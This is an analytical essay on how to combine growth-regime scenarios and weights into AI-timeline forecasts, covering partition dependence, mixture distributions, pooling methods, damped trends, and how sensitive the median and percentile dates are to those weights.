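When people divide probability among a list of options, they drift toward giving each an equal share, so their answers depend on how the list divides up the possibilities. Psychologists call this partition dependence. Splitting one option into two usually raises the total probability they give it.

In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students about the cause of death of a randomly chosen American. One group estimated the probability of a natural cause and gave 58% on average. Another group estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and these estimates added up to 73%. Splitting unnatural causes into accidents, homicide and others raised the total from 32% to 53%. Naming the parts of a category made the whole category seem more likely.

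In Tversky and Koehler's theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description A has a degree of support s(A), and the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A general description can have less support than its parts combined, because people don't think of all the parts, or don't give them full weight, until someone lists them. Tversky and Koehler also discuss *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), in which people estimated the probabilities of different reasons a car might fail to start. The probability they gave to causes other than the battery, fuel system or engine rose from 22% to 44% when the researchers listed those other causes separately.

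Forgetting can't fully explain the bias. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) ran five studies with both distinct events and numerical ranges. They argue that people start by giving every option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

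A simple formula shows what this could do to AI scenarios. Suppose a panelist's answer for each of n options is

answer = α · (1/n) + (1 − α) · belief

where α is the strength of the pull toward equal shares. Let α be 0.3, and let the panelist believe that slow or no progress has a 30% chance, moderate progress 50% and rapid progress 20%. A survey could offer these three options, or it could split the lowest or the highest one:

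| Option | Belief | Three options | "Slow" split in two | "Rapid" split in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 10% | | 14.5% | |
| Slow | 20% | | 21.5% | |
| *Slow or stagnation* | *30%* | *31%* | *36%* | *28.5%* |
| Moderate | 50% | 45% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Rapid | 15% | | | 18% |
| Beyond rapid | 5% | | | 11% |
| *Rapid or beyond* | *20%* | *24%* | *21.5%* | *29%* |

The panelist's beliefs are the same in every column. Slow progress looks much more likely than rapid progress when stagnation is listed separately, but slightly less likely when superhuman AI is listed separately. The rarest options change most in proportion, with "beyond rapid" more than doubling from 5% to 11%. Rare options also matter most for the earliest and latest dates in a forecast.

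Yarrow's proposed fourth option would therefore probably have raised the total for slow progress, whether or not the original 28% was too low. One commenter, who had recommended a grant to the institute, argued that the modest weight on "slow" showed that panelists didn't find that scenario too demanding. Yarrow replied that you can't tell how much a question's wording affected the answers if you ask only one version. Partition dependence is a specific reason to agree. Yarrow also cited an earlier survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of rare events.

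The institute could measure the effect by giving random halves of the panel different lists. The report's author said LEAP was including tests of framing. Surveys can also avoid named options by asking for quantiles, such as the time horizons that panelists think AI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of exceeding. These answers have their own biases, but the survey's designers no longer choose how many slow-progress scenarios to list.

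### Scenarios with economic forecasts attached

A mixture needs a distribution for each scenario as well as weights. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected both for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. In a separate survey between October 2025 and February 2026, they put the three LEAP scenarios to 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants gave a probability for each scenario, a forecast of the US economy under each one, and an overall forecast.

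The economists' average probabilities were 38.6% for slow, 47.4% for moderate and 14.0% for rapid. Superforecasters gave 45.0% to slow and 12.6% to rapid. Both groups' figures for rapid progress were well below LEAP's 23% for the same scenario. The gap can't be attributed to one cause, because the panels differed and this survey's respondents were asked for a probability rather than a share of votes. Timing also seems to have mattered, since Karger and colleagues report that LEAP panelists surveyed in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario more weight than their own participants did.

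The answers also give a rough limit on partition dependence. In the formula above, an answer for one of three options can't be lower than α/3. Half of the economists gave the rapid scenario 10% or less, so their α can't exceed 0.3, the value in the example. A quarter gave it 6.7% or less, so their α can't exceed 0.2. An α of 0.2 would still matter for rare outcomes, because it would add nearly seven percentage points to an option that the respondent thinks has almost no chance.

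The economists' forecasts for annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) were:

| Scenario | Weight | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Weighted average | | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Economists' overall forecast | | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The later figures for slow and moderate progress come from Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. The growth figures are medians, which don't generally average this way, so the close match with the overall forecasts is only a rough check. It suggests the economists weren't ignoring their own probabilities when they forecast overall growth. They expected most of the effect of rapid progress to arrive slowly, because companies took decades to reorganize around electricity and personal computers.

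Individual answers were less consistent. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. That gap alone gives their overall forecast a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. If they then give a narrow overall range, the variance left over for the slower scenarios comes out negative, which is impossible. Karger and colleagues dropped such answers from their analysis of variance. On average, these were about a tenth of the economists' forecasts and nearly a third of the public's. Some of the inconsistencies may come from the shape of the curves the researchers fitted rather than from respondents' confusion.

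The analysis separates uncertainty about which scenario will happen from uncertainty about growth within a scenario. For growth to 2030, uncertainty about the scenario accounted for only 5% of the economists' total variance. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist's 80% range ran from 1.2% to 5.5%, which overlaps heavily with the overall range of 1.0% to 4.0%. The economists also disagreed mostly about what AI would do to the economy. Differences over growth within a scenario made up 16% of the variance, compared with 0.3% for differences over the scenarios' probabilities.

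Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree more about AI's economic effects than about its pace. The list of scenarios may have contributed to this result. The survey didn't ask for ranges in the slow and moderate scenarios, so the analysis combines them and counts disagreement about which of the two will happen as disagreement within a scenario. Someone who expects AI to barely meet the description of the rapid scenario also puts weight on the same scenario as someone who expects AI to go far beyond it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the possibility that the survey missed the most extreme views about progress, but they judge from the written explanations that different readings of the scenarios had little effect.

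The 5% applies to GDP over a few years and gives little information about milestone dates. Two regimes can imply almost the same economic growth by 2030 but arrival dates for the automated coder that are ten years apart.

### Scenarios without weights

In February 2026, the OECD published four trajectories for AI to 2030. They are close to the usual growth regimes, with progress either stalling, slowing, continuing or accelerating. The OECD presents all four as plausible without saying how plausible each is.

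A reader who weighted the four trajectories equally would put 25% on a stall and 50% on growth below the current trend, only because two of the trajectories describe such growth. If the OECD had described two kinds of acceleration and one kind of slowdown, the same reader would be much more optimistic about progress without knowing any more about AI.

The UK Government Office for Science's five scenarios from 2026 are also unweighted. Equal shares would make even less sense for scenarios that combine several uncertainties, as the office's earlier set of five from 2023 does with AI's capability, safety, ownership, use and international setting. One of these, "AI Disappoints", is fairly close to a plateau in capability, while others differ mainly in who controls AI or how people use it. Such scenarios can overlap or leave gaps between them, so a forecaster would have to rewrite them as a complete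 set of separate possibilities before weighting them, for example by using LEAP's "best match" rule.

The scenarios are still just as useful for testing plans, their usual purpose, despite those gaps. A ministry can find out that its policy on computing power would fail if progress stalled, even without a probability for a stall. But it needs at least a rough probability to decide how much to spend on preventing that failure.

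### The older argument over probabilities

Scenario planners have long had practical reasons to avoid probabilities. Peter Schwartz, who led scenario planning at Shell, advised against assigning them in *The Art of the Long View* (1991), because managers tend to take only the most probable scenario seriously. He also warned against offering three scenarios, since people treat the middle one as the forecast. Readers could easily do the same with LEAP's moderate scenario, which has almost half of the weight.

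Climate researchers had the same argument after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 emissions scenarios in 2000 without saying which were more likely. Schneider (2001), in *What is 'Dangerous' Climate Change?*, objected that policymakers need probabilities to judge risks, and that less informed users would make up their own if the experts who wrote the scenarios didn't provide them. Grübler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate*, replied that emissions depend on choices people haven't yet made. They argued that researchers can't estimate the frequency of such choices as they can with repeated physical measurements, and that a set of scenarios isn't a random sample of futures.

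In *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* (2001), Wigley and Raper treated the IPCC's emissions scenarios as equally likely and combined them with uncertainty about the climate, as Schneider had expected users to do. This gave a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9°C of warming between 1990 and 2100, narrower than the IPCC's unweighted range of 1.4 to 5.8°C. Their assumption was explicit, so anyone could replace it, but their range still depended partly on how many high-emission scenarios the IPCC had happened to write.

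Leaving out probabilities caused a different problem later. With no official probability, people took the label "business as usual" to mean that a scenario was likely. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'Business as Usual' Story Is Misleading*, complained that many studies presented a very high emissions scenario as the expected result of current policy, although it had become increasingly unlikely.

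In *Improving the Way We Think About Projecting Future Energy Use and Emissions of Carbon Dioxide*, Morgan and Keith (2008) preferred to put probabilities on ranges of the quantity that matters rather than on detailed stories. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly, yet often makes it feel more convincing. For example, LEAP's rapid scenario combines prize-winning novels, household plumbing and off-road driving. Hardly anyone would expect all of these to come true together, so the scenario's weight has to refer to the wider range of futures that resemble it.

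The objection about human choices also applies to AI, since companies and governments can decide to slow development. Forecasters can address this by stating their policy assumptions, as the AI Futures Project does. The resulting probabilities apply only under those assumptions, but when a forecast is meant to inform a decision, this seems better than giving no weights, because readers can see the assumptions and change them. Schwartz's advice still makes sense for a workshop whose only purpose is to find weak points in a plan.

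## Turning curves and weights into one distribution

With Fₖ(t) for the chance of arrival by date t under regime k, and wₖ for that regime's weight, the weighted sum introduced earlier is

F(t) = Σ wₖ · Fₖ(t)

The chance of arrival in any single year adds up in the same way.

Few regimes have an Fₖ that anyone can write down exactly, so forecasters usually simulate. In the simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two models, each run goes roughly as follows:

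1. Draw a regime according to the forecaster's weights.
2. Draw the uncertain quantities, such as the current doubling time (80% range 2.5 to 9 months) and the horizon a superhuman coder needs.
3. Compute the crossing date from the curve, allowing for AI's help with research. Add the time it takes to make the AI fast and cheap enough (median four months) and subtract the companies' lead over their public models (median 1.2 months).

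The share of runs that have arrived by date t is an estimate of F(t). Lifland used 5,000 runs to compare versions of the model, which gives a sampling error of about 0.7 percentage points for a probability near 50%. That error is far smaller than the disagreement over weights.

The second step uses one range of doubling times for all three regimes. But if growth has been accelerating, it should be faster today than a straight line through the same past data would suggest. The shared range therefore puts the regimes' forecast dates closer together than separate fits would.

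### The median, the spread and the mean

In an invented example of a mixture, acceleration and slowdown each have a 50% probability. If growth accelerates, the time until AI reaches the threshold follows a bell curve with a mean of 4 years and a standard deviation of 1 year. If growth slows, the bell curve has a mean of 12 years and a standard deviation of 2 years.

The mean of a mixture is the weighted average of the regimes' means, here 8 years. The median can't be calculated this way. The weighted average of the regimes' medians is also 8 years, but F(t) reaches 50% after 6.7 years. By then, F(t) includes almost all of the accelerating regime's probability and very little of the slowing regime's.

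The chance of arrival in the twelve months centered on the median is also low, at 1%, compared with 19% for the twelve months centered on year 4. The median still divides the probability in half, so it can be used to judge whether arrival is more likely before or after a given date, but it is a poor estimate of when arrival will happen.

The variance has two parts:

variance = Σ wₖσₖ² + Σ wₖ(μₖ − μ)²

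Here μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation under regime k, and μ is the overall mean. The first part is the average variance within the regimes, 2.5 in the example, and the second is the variance between them, 16. The total variance of 18.5 gives a standard deviation of 4.3 years, more than twice that of either regime. Measuring the current doubling time more precisely could shrink only the first part, which is about 14% of the total.

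A mixture also changes as time passes, even if nobody publishes new data. If six years pass without arrival, the accelerating regime's weight falls from 50% to about 2%, because such a long wait was very unlikely under that regime. The median moves from 6.7 years to almost 12, so a forecaster's date can slip by five years even if the forecaster made no mistake.

Real forecasts tend to have a long late tail rather than two distinct peaks, but the median and the most likely date still differ. In Lifland's May 2025 version of the more detailed model, the median for the superhuman coder was March 2030, while the most likely years were 2027 and 2028, about equally, so one person could quote 2027 and another 2030 from the same distribution. The simpler model had a median of February 2029 and a most likely year of 2027.

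If a plateau gives the mixture any probability that the milestone never arrives, the mixture has no mean date. The median exists only if that probability is below 50%, and the 90th percentile only if it is below 10%. Lifland's August 2026 forecast for the automated coder had a 90th percentile of October 2070, so he can't have given more than a 10% chance that it never arrives.

Simulations also have to end at some date, and the modeler must decide how to treat runs that haven't reached the forecast event by then. Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in meteorology. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, they forecast the first hard freeze of the season in Norway and nearby regions from simulated temperature paths. Some paths ended before the temperature fell below 0°C, and the team counted these as freezing at an unknown later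 date.

That is reasonable for frost, but an AI run that hasn't arrived by 2050 might be slow or might have levelled off for good. Lifland and Jurkovic use ">2050" at the upper end of a range to mean a late date, since none of their regimes levels off. In a model with a plateau, the same label would cover both cases, and a reader couldn't work out the probability of never arriving.

### Moss's equal weights

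*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes an imagined reader who gives 50% to each of Moss's two accelerating curves, a mixture that can serve as a worked example. The threshold is the 125-year horizon, this time at 80% success.

The dates depend on what 80% success means. It can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length (the "typical" version) or to a task picked at random from all those of that length (the "marginal" version). Random tasks include some unusually hard ones, which delay the crossing:

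| Path of ability | Typical task | Random task | 95% range, random task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | February 2030 | December 2030 | February 2029 to December 2033 |
| Power law | September 2030 | September 2031 | September 2029 to March 2035 |
| Equal mixture | June 2030 | April 2031 | |

The dates are means, so they can be averaged. Moss gives no range for the mixture, but we can estimate a rough one by treating the two distributions as bell curves. Their standard deviations are about 15 and 17 months and their means are nine months apart, so the gap between the means contributes only about 7% of the mixture's variance. The mixture has a single peak and is barely wider than either curve alone.

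This mixture offers little protection against choosing the wrong regime because it leaves out the S-curve and the straight line, which gives August 2034 for random tasks. The data hardly separate the four curves, so the reader's belief in acceleration is the only reason to leave out the S-curve. With 20% on the S-curve and 40% on each accelerating curve, the distribution would no longer have a mean, and its median would be about five months later.

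### Averaging dates or multiplying densities

Adding probabilities is not the only way to combine distributions. A forecaster could instead average the dates at each percentile, so that the new 10th percentile is the weighted average of the regimes' 10th percentiles, and so on:

F⁻¹(p) = Σ wₖ · Fₖ⁻¹(p)

Statisticians call this quantile averaging. Another method, logarithmic pooling, multiplies the densities fₖ after raising each to the power of its weight, and then rescales the product so that it adds up to 1:

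f(t) ∝ Π fₖ(t)^wₖ

The three methods give very different forecasts for the two regimes above, in years from now:

| Method | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of taking over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding probabilities | 3.2 | 6.7 | 13.7 | 42% |
| Averaging quantiles | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 9% |
| Multiplying densities | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.2 | 0.03% |

Averaging quantiles produces a bell curve centered on year 8, a date that both regimes make unlikely. Its 80% range runs from 6.1 to 9.9 years, which has a probability of only 8% under the mixture. Multiplying densities, or logarithmic pooling, favors dates that neither regime rules out, so the result falls between the two regimes but closer to the narrower one. It also can't produce two humps from two bell curves. *LLM-Prior* (2025) cites a proof that logarithmic pooling of log-concave distributions, a single-humped family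 that includes the bell curve, always produces another log-concave distribution.

The methods differ even more when one regime is a plateau. Suppose one regime, with 95% weight, is certain to reach the threshold, and a plateau regime, with 5%, never does. Adding probabilities gives a 5% chance of never reaching the threshold. Averaging quantiles gives a 100% chance, because every percentile of the plateau regime's arrival date is infinitely far away, and so is any average that includes it. Multiplying gives no distribution, because each regime assigns zero probability to every outcome the other allows. If the plateau regime instead had a small chance of reaching the threshold, multiplying would give a 0% chance of never reaching it.

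The right method depends on why the distributions differ. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) recommends adding probabilities when each distribution describes a different way the world might be, and averaging quantiles when the distributions are noisy estimates of the same thing.

They tested this advice on simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000. When two models assumed that immunity fades and two assumed that it lasts, adding probabilities scored better than averaging quantiles for 84% of simulated outcomes for total cases. The total would usually be 500 to 1,000 if immunity lasted and 1,500 to 2,000 if it faded, but averaging quantiles produced a distribution with one of its humps between 1,000 and 1,500. For the peak number of weekly cases, the models differed mainly in their estimates of how fast the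 disease spreads, and averaging quantiles scored better 54% of the time. That rose to 71% when the true rate of spread was the average of the models' estimates.

Disagreement over growth regimes resembles the disagreement over immunity, since the horizon either levels off or doesn't. Disagreement over the current doubling time is more like disagreement over how fast a disease spreads. A forecaster could therefore average people's quantiles within a regime and add probabilities across regimes. But even within a regime, averaging quantiles can make a forecast too confident. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* shows that averaging quantiles gives the same mean as adding probabilities, with less variance. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* examined 49 studies of expert judgment and found that in 28 of them, a standard test at the 5% level would reject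 the hypothesis that the averaged quantiles were accurate.

### The case for multiplying

Some researchers defend logarithmic pooling, which for a yes-or-no question amounts to averaging log odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) interprets the result as the view of an imaginary expert whose evidence is as strong as the average of everyone's. The method gives extreme forecasts more influence than a plain average does. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one expert gives an event a 0.1% chance and another gives it 50%. The logarithmic pool is about 3%, whereas the plain average is 25%.

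The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average of the probabilities when one of several models is roughly right and nobody knows which. It also notes that averaging log odds may give probabilities that don't sum to 100%. If three experts each give 50% to a different one of three possible outcomes and 25% to each of the others, averaging log odds gives every outcome 32.5%, although one of them must happen. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the probability of one outcome depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

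Commenters replied that averaging log odds works better in practice on the forecasting site Metaculus. One of them also simulated forecasters who watch the same stream of news for different lengths of time. The forecasters who watch longest know most and tend to give the most extreme probabilities, so a method that gives extreme forecasts more influence does better.

That reply is convincing for people but not for regimes. The accelerating regime in the example gives almost no chance to arrival after ten years because it assumes acceleration, not because it has better information. The weights also differ in meaning: *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions* (de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2015) describes them as measures of how reliable each source is, whereas a regime's weight is the probability that it is the true one.

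This difference also answers a more technical argument for multiplying. With logarithmic pooling, a forecaster gets the same answer whether they update each distribution on new data and then pool, or pool first and then update. When they add probabilities with fixed weights, the order can change the answer. But new data should also change the regimes' weights, through the Bayes factors, and if the forecaster updates both the weights and the distributions, the order doesn't matter for a mixture either.

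### Why a sum of good forecasts can be too wide

A well-known objection to adding probabilities is that a weighted sum of different calibrated forecasts is too spread out, as Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions*. A forecast is calibrated if outcomes fall below its 10th percentile 10% of the time, below its 20th percentile 20% of the time, and so on.

The proof uses the percentile at which the outcome falls in each forecast, written as a number Z between 0 and 1. If a forecast is calibrated, every value of Z is equally likely, so Z has a variance of 1/12. For a weighted sum of forecasts, Z is the weighted average of the individual Zs. Unless the individual Zs are perfectly correlated, their average has a variance below 1/12, so outcomes land near the middle of the combined forecast too often. With two equally weighted forecasts whose Zs have a correlation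 of 0.5, the variance is three quarters of what it should be.

The theorem applies to forecasts that are each calibrated on their own, but the distributions for individual growth regimes are not. If acceleration has a 50% chance, the distribution that assumes it will give dates that are far too early half of the time. Only the mixture can be calibrated, and it is exactly calibrated if the weights and each regime's distribution are correct. The theorem is therefore not a reason to narrow a mixture of regimes.

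The extra width does matter when someone combines complete forecasts, such as the AI Futures Project's three methods for dating the automated coder or the answers of a panel. Even then it can help, because the individual forecasts are often too narrow, as Gneiting and Ranjan note, and the extra width makes up for some of that.

Statisticians can also correct the width directly. Cunen and colleagues compare methods that do this with extra parameters, which they estimate from past forecasts and outcomes for 103 locations. Nobody has a comparable record of automated coders, so AI forecasters would have to choose these parameters by judgment.

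### Regimes that change along the way

So far, each regime has applied to the whole forecast, as in the first AI 2027 model. Letting the regime change partway through, as Lifland's revision did, can affect the forecast as much as the weights do.

Suppose that growth runs at either two or four doublings a year, with equal probability. If the rate is fixed at the start, ten years bring either 20 or 40 doublings, with a standard deviation of 10. If the rate is drawn again every year, slow and fast years mostly cancel out, and the standard deviation is only 3.2. A threshold 30 doublings away then takes about ten years to reach, instead of either seven and a half or fifteen. Frequent switching between rates merges the two peaks in the forecast distribution into one and makes the forecast look much more certain. A forecaster who assumes frequent switching needs a reason to think that slow and fast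 periods are short.

A simpler kind of switching gives the trend a constant chance of ending each year. Let φ be the chance that it survives a year, and suppose that growth stops for good when it ends. The chance of reaching a threshold n years of growth away is φⁿ. With a 10% yearly chance of ending, φ is 0.9:

| Years of growth needed | Chance of reaching the threshold | Probability of never |
|---|---|---|
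| 3 | 73% | 27% |
| 6 | 53% | 47% |
| 12 | 28% | 72% |

If growth has some chance of stalling each year, the probability that a threshold is never reached rises with its distance. A fixed weight on a plateau with a known ceiling instead adds the same probability of never reaching the threshold for every threshold above that ceiling. The yearly chance seems more natural for a forecaster who suspects that long trends tend to stall but has no idea where a ceiling might be.

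Averaging the runs gives a familiar curve. If the trend adds b doublings a year, the average growth after h years is

b · (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

This is the formula for a damped trend, a standard forecasting method in which each year's projected growth is a fixed fraction of the previous year's. Forecasters adopted it because it worked. Gardner and McKenzie later justified it in *Damped trend exponential smoothing* by showing that it minimizes squared forecast error when a trend persists from one period to the next with probability φ and is otherwise replaced by a new, unrelated slope. A trend lasts φ/(1 − φ) periods on average, or nine years when φ is 0.9.

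A curve that bends gently can therefore be the average of many paths that stop abruptly, and reading a date off it is a mistake. With three doublings a year and φ at 0.9, the damped curve reaches a threshold nine doublings away after about 3.9 years, but each run either reaches it after exactly three years or never does. The damped curve also never rises above 27 doublings, although 35% of runs last the ten years it takes to reach 30. To forecast a date, a modeler has to simulate the separate paths and count arrivals. Gardner and McKenzie also point out that sudden changes of slope give much wider prediction intervals than smooth damping, even though the central forecast is the same.

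In *Why the damped trend works* (2009), Gardner and McKenzie looked at how often real trends need damping by fitting the damped trend method to 3,003 data series from a forecasting competition. The best fit included damping in 84% or 70% of the series, depending on how they set the starting values. In about a quarter of the series, the best fit was a version with a fixed early trend that gradually dies out.

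This is good evidence that trends in general often fade, but weaker evidence about AI. The fits capped φ at 1, so they could not have detected acceleration. They also used straight-line trends in ordinary units, whereas the time horizon follows a straight line only on a logarithmic scale. The damped formula is right only if the slopes that replace a broken trend average zero. Both breaks in METR's and OpenAI's series were upward, and a forecaster who expects the next one to be upward too should let some runs speed up after a break, which damping can't do.

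## How much the answer moves when the weights change

The data are consistent with many different weights, so a forecaster needs to know how much the choice of weights changes the result. The choice hardly matters if moving ten percentage points from one regime to another shifts the median by a month, but if it shifts the median by a year, two people with the same curves and data can publish quite different dates.

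Let q be the date at which a forecast reaches some probability p. When p is 50%, q is the median. Suppose a forecaster takes weight from regime 2, gives it to regime 1 and leaves the other regimes alone. If w is regime 1's weight and c is the two regimes' combined weight, then

p = w · F₁(q) + (c − w) · F₂(q) + (the other regimes' share)

Since p is fixed, q has to move when w changes. Differentiating with respect to w gives

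0 = F₁(q) − F₂(q) + f(q) · dq/dw

where f is the density of the whole mixture, meaning the probability per year around a given date. Therefore

dq/dw = −(F₁(q) − F₂(q)) / f(q)

The numerator is the difference between the two regimes' probabilities that AI will have reached the milestone by date q. If both probabilities are 60%, moving weight between the regimes doesn't change q. The denominator is the amount of probability near q. When it is small, a small change in weights can move q a long way.

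The median date is most sensitive to the weights when it falls between two peaks in the combined forecast. For a small change in the weights, the median moves in proportion to the difference between the two regimes' probabilities of arrival by that date, divided by the combined probability density there. Between the peaks, arrival has almost certainly happened under the early regime and almost certainly hasn't under the late one, so the difference is close to its maximum of 1 and the density is low.

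### An example with three regimes

Suppose AI's arrival date follows a bell curve centered on 2029 with a standard deviation of 1 year if growth accelerates, and one centered on 2033 with a standard deviation of 1.5 years if growth continues at its present rate. Suppose also that AI never arrives if growth plateaus. With weights of 45%, 45% and 10% on these scenarios, the median arrival date is about 2031.3.

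At that date F₁ is 0.99, F₂ is 0.12 and the density is 0.075 per year, so dq/dw is about −11.5 years. Each percentage point moved from continuation to acceleration makes the median about 1.4 months earlier. The formula is accurate only for small changes, because the density changes as the median moves. Moving ten points the other way, to 35/55/10, delays the median by ten months, to about 2032.1, whereas the formula gives a delay of fourteen months.

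| Acceleration / continuation / plateau | Median | Shift in median per point of weight | Chance of arrival before 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 2029.6 | 0.3 months | 11% |
| 55 / 35 / 10 | 2030.2 | 0.9 months | 9% |
| 45 / 45 / 10 | 2031.3 | 1.4 months | 7% |
| 35 / 55 / 10 | 2032.1 | 0.7 months | 6% |
| 20 / 70 / 10 | 2032.7 | 0.4 months | 3% |

A forecaster's median date is least stable when their weights are spread most evenly across the regimes. If they put 70% on acceleration, that weight could be off by several points without moving the date much.

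The median is also less sensitive to the weights when each regime's own distribution is wider. Doubling both standard deviations would fill in the dip and halve the shift at 45/45/10, to 0.7 months per point. So a forecaster who is too confident about the dates within each regime also gets a median that depends too heavily on the weights.

Moving one percentage point of weight from acceleration to the plateau delays the median date by 1.6 months. Moving it from continuation causes a delay of only 0.2 months, because under continuation the milestone would probably arrive after the median date anyway.

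### When the 90th percentile becomes "never"

The upper percentiles are much more sensitive to the plateau. Here the other two regimes share the remaining weight equally:

| Weight on the plateau | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2030.6 | 2034.3 |
| 5% | 2030.9 | 2034.9 |
| 9% | 2031.2 | 2036.0 |
| 9.9% | 2031.3 | 2037.3 |
| 10% or more | 2031.3 or later | never |

Raising the plateau's weight from 9% to 9.9% moves the 90th percentile by more than a year, and at 10% there is no longer a 90th percentile date. The density that far into the tail is close to zero, so the formula gives a very large shift for a tiny change in weight. The same happens to the 80th percentile when the plateau's weight reaches 20%.

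A 90th percentile is hard to interpret when the probability of "never" is near 10%, because nobody can judge the chance of a plateau to within a point or two. If Lifland gave an 8% chance that the automated coder never arrives, raising that to 10% would have moved his 90th percentile from October 2070 to "never".

### The AI Futures Model and the doubling factor

Changing only the doubling factor d in the AI Futures Model shifts the forecast date for the automated coder between 2028 and 2050, the largest reported sensitivity. Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's original time-horizon paper, reported this range in his January 2026 note for METR and added that there was little data to settle the value of d.

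Moving d only part of the way across that range can change the forecast by years. With the default settings on the model's website in early 2026, changing d from 0.92 to 1 moved the predicted arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, from July 2034 to some time after 2045. With another set of parameters on the site, chosen to represent a 2027 scenario, changing d from 0.85 to 1 moved the date from December 2027 to November 2034.

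Part of the delay comes after the automated coder arrives. Users of the website found that raising d from 0.90 to 1 lengthened the time from the automated coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four. Since d only helps set how much effective compute an automated coder needs, this stage probably takes longer because it starts later, when compute is growing more slowly.

One user tested this by delaying the automated coder in two ways. Raising d to 0.99 moved its arrival to January 2040, and raising the current doubling time to 9.5 months instead moved it to December 2039. Superintelligence followed four years and two months later in both cases. A change of regime that directly affects only the first stage can therefore move a distant milestone further than a near one.

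The size of the effect also depends on the other settings. The AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 that Kokotajlo's exponential run put the automated coder in 2034, but a user who set d to 1 on the default settings got 2042. This is probably partly because Kokotajlo required a much shorter time horizon, which leaves fewer doublings for the curves to separate.

Kokotajlo then tried the exponential curve with a doubling time of about four months, close to the recent pace, and the date moved earlier, to 2030. The faster current trend offset four of the five years that giving up acceleration had added. He wasn't sure the comparison was fair, because someone who stops believing in acceleration might also interpret long horizons differently and should perhaps change the required horizon too.

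### How much acceleration mattered in AI 2027

With every setting in the simpler AI 2027 model at its median, the AI Futures Project gives January 2027 for the superhuman coder under superexponential growth and September 2028, 20 months later, under exponential growth. The crossing times given earlier for Lifland's ten-year threshold, which assume no help from AI with research, differ by 36 months. That help shortens the slower path more because it has more time to build up.

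The group's later model put the same milestone in December 2031, 39 months after even the exponential run. Rebuilding the model therefore changed the date more than switching the curve did. A forecaster who varies only the weights will miss this kind of uncertainty.

In the May 2025 appendix to the forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic, Lifland separated two sources of acceleration: the shape of the time-horizon curve and AI's help with research. He compared the models' forecasts with versions that left out one or both sources, and with a version in which every run accelerated from the start. The shape of the curve mattered much more in the simpler model than in benchmarks-and-gaps, which uses time horizons for only part of the path. AI's help with research mattered in both models.

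People who reran the original benchmarks-and-gaps code without assuming any help from AI reported medians two to four years later for Lifland's settings. In one comparison, the median moved by four years but the most likely date hardly moved, so someone who looked only at the most likely date would have concluded that the assumption made little difference.

A critic who studied the code argued that these two sources of acceleration practically determined the headline result, and that forecasts of compute and the required abilities contributed little. The May revision partly supports this. New schedules for compute and research staff growth left the simpler model's median unchanged and moved the other model's median by two and four months. However, the required horizon and the current doubling time can matter a lot when growth isn't accelerating.

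### The regime beside the doubling time and the required horizon

The table below applies the formula for adding up doublings for a direct comparison. It starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and uses Lifland's April 2025 estimates of the current doubling time (4.5 months, 80% range 2.5 to 9) and the required horizon (ten years, 80% range one month to 1,200 years). It leaves out AI's help with research.

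| Curve | Months with both at their medians | Doubling time varied over its range | Required horizon varied over its range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating (d = 0.9) | 37 | 21 to 74 | 28 to 41 |
| Exponential (d = 1) | 73 | 41 to 147 | 42 to 104 |
| Slowing (d = 1.1) | 168 | 93 to 335 | 65 to 365 |

If growth accelerates, raising the required horizon from one month to 1,200 years adds only 13 months to the forecast. The same change adds about five years if growth is exponential and 25 years if it slows. The critic's observation that the required abilities had little effect therefore holds only for the accelerating runs. The result of a sensitivity test that changes one input at a time depends on which growth pattern it starts from.

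The current doubling time matters under every regime because it stretches or shrinks the whole path in proportion. Varying it across its range can move the date about as much as changing the curve. Measurements have narrowed that range since 2025, but d is still mostly a judgment. In the user's test, a doubling time of 9.5 months delayed the automated coder as much as a d of 0.99. No recent data support a doubling time that long, but METR's data can't rule out a d of 0.99.

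In their April 2026 update, Kokotajlo and colleagues revised the doubling time but not d. Updating the doubling time often makes sense, but a forecast can then change with each new measurement while its most influential assumption stays the same.

### Fewer doublings, less dependence on the curve

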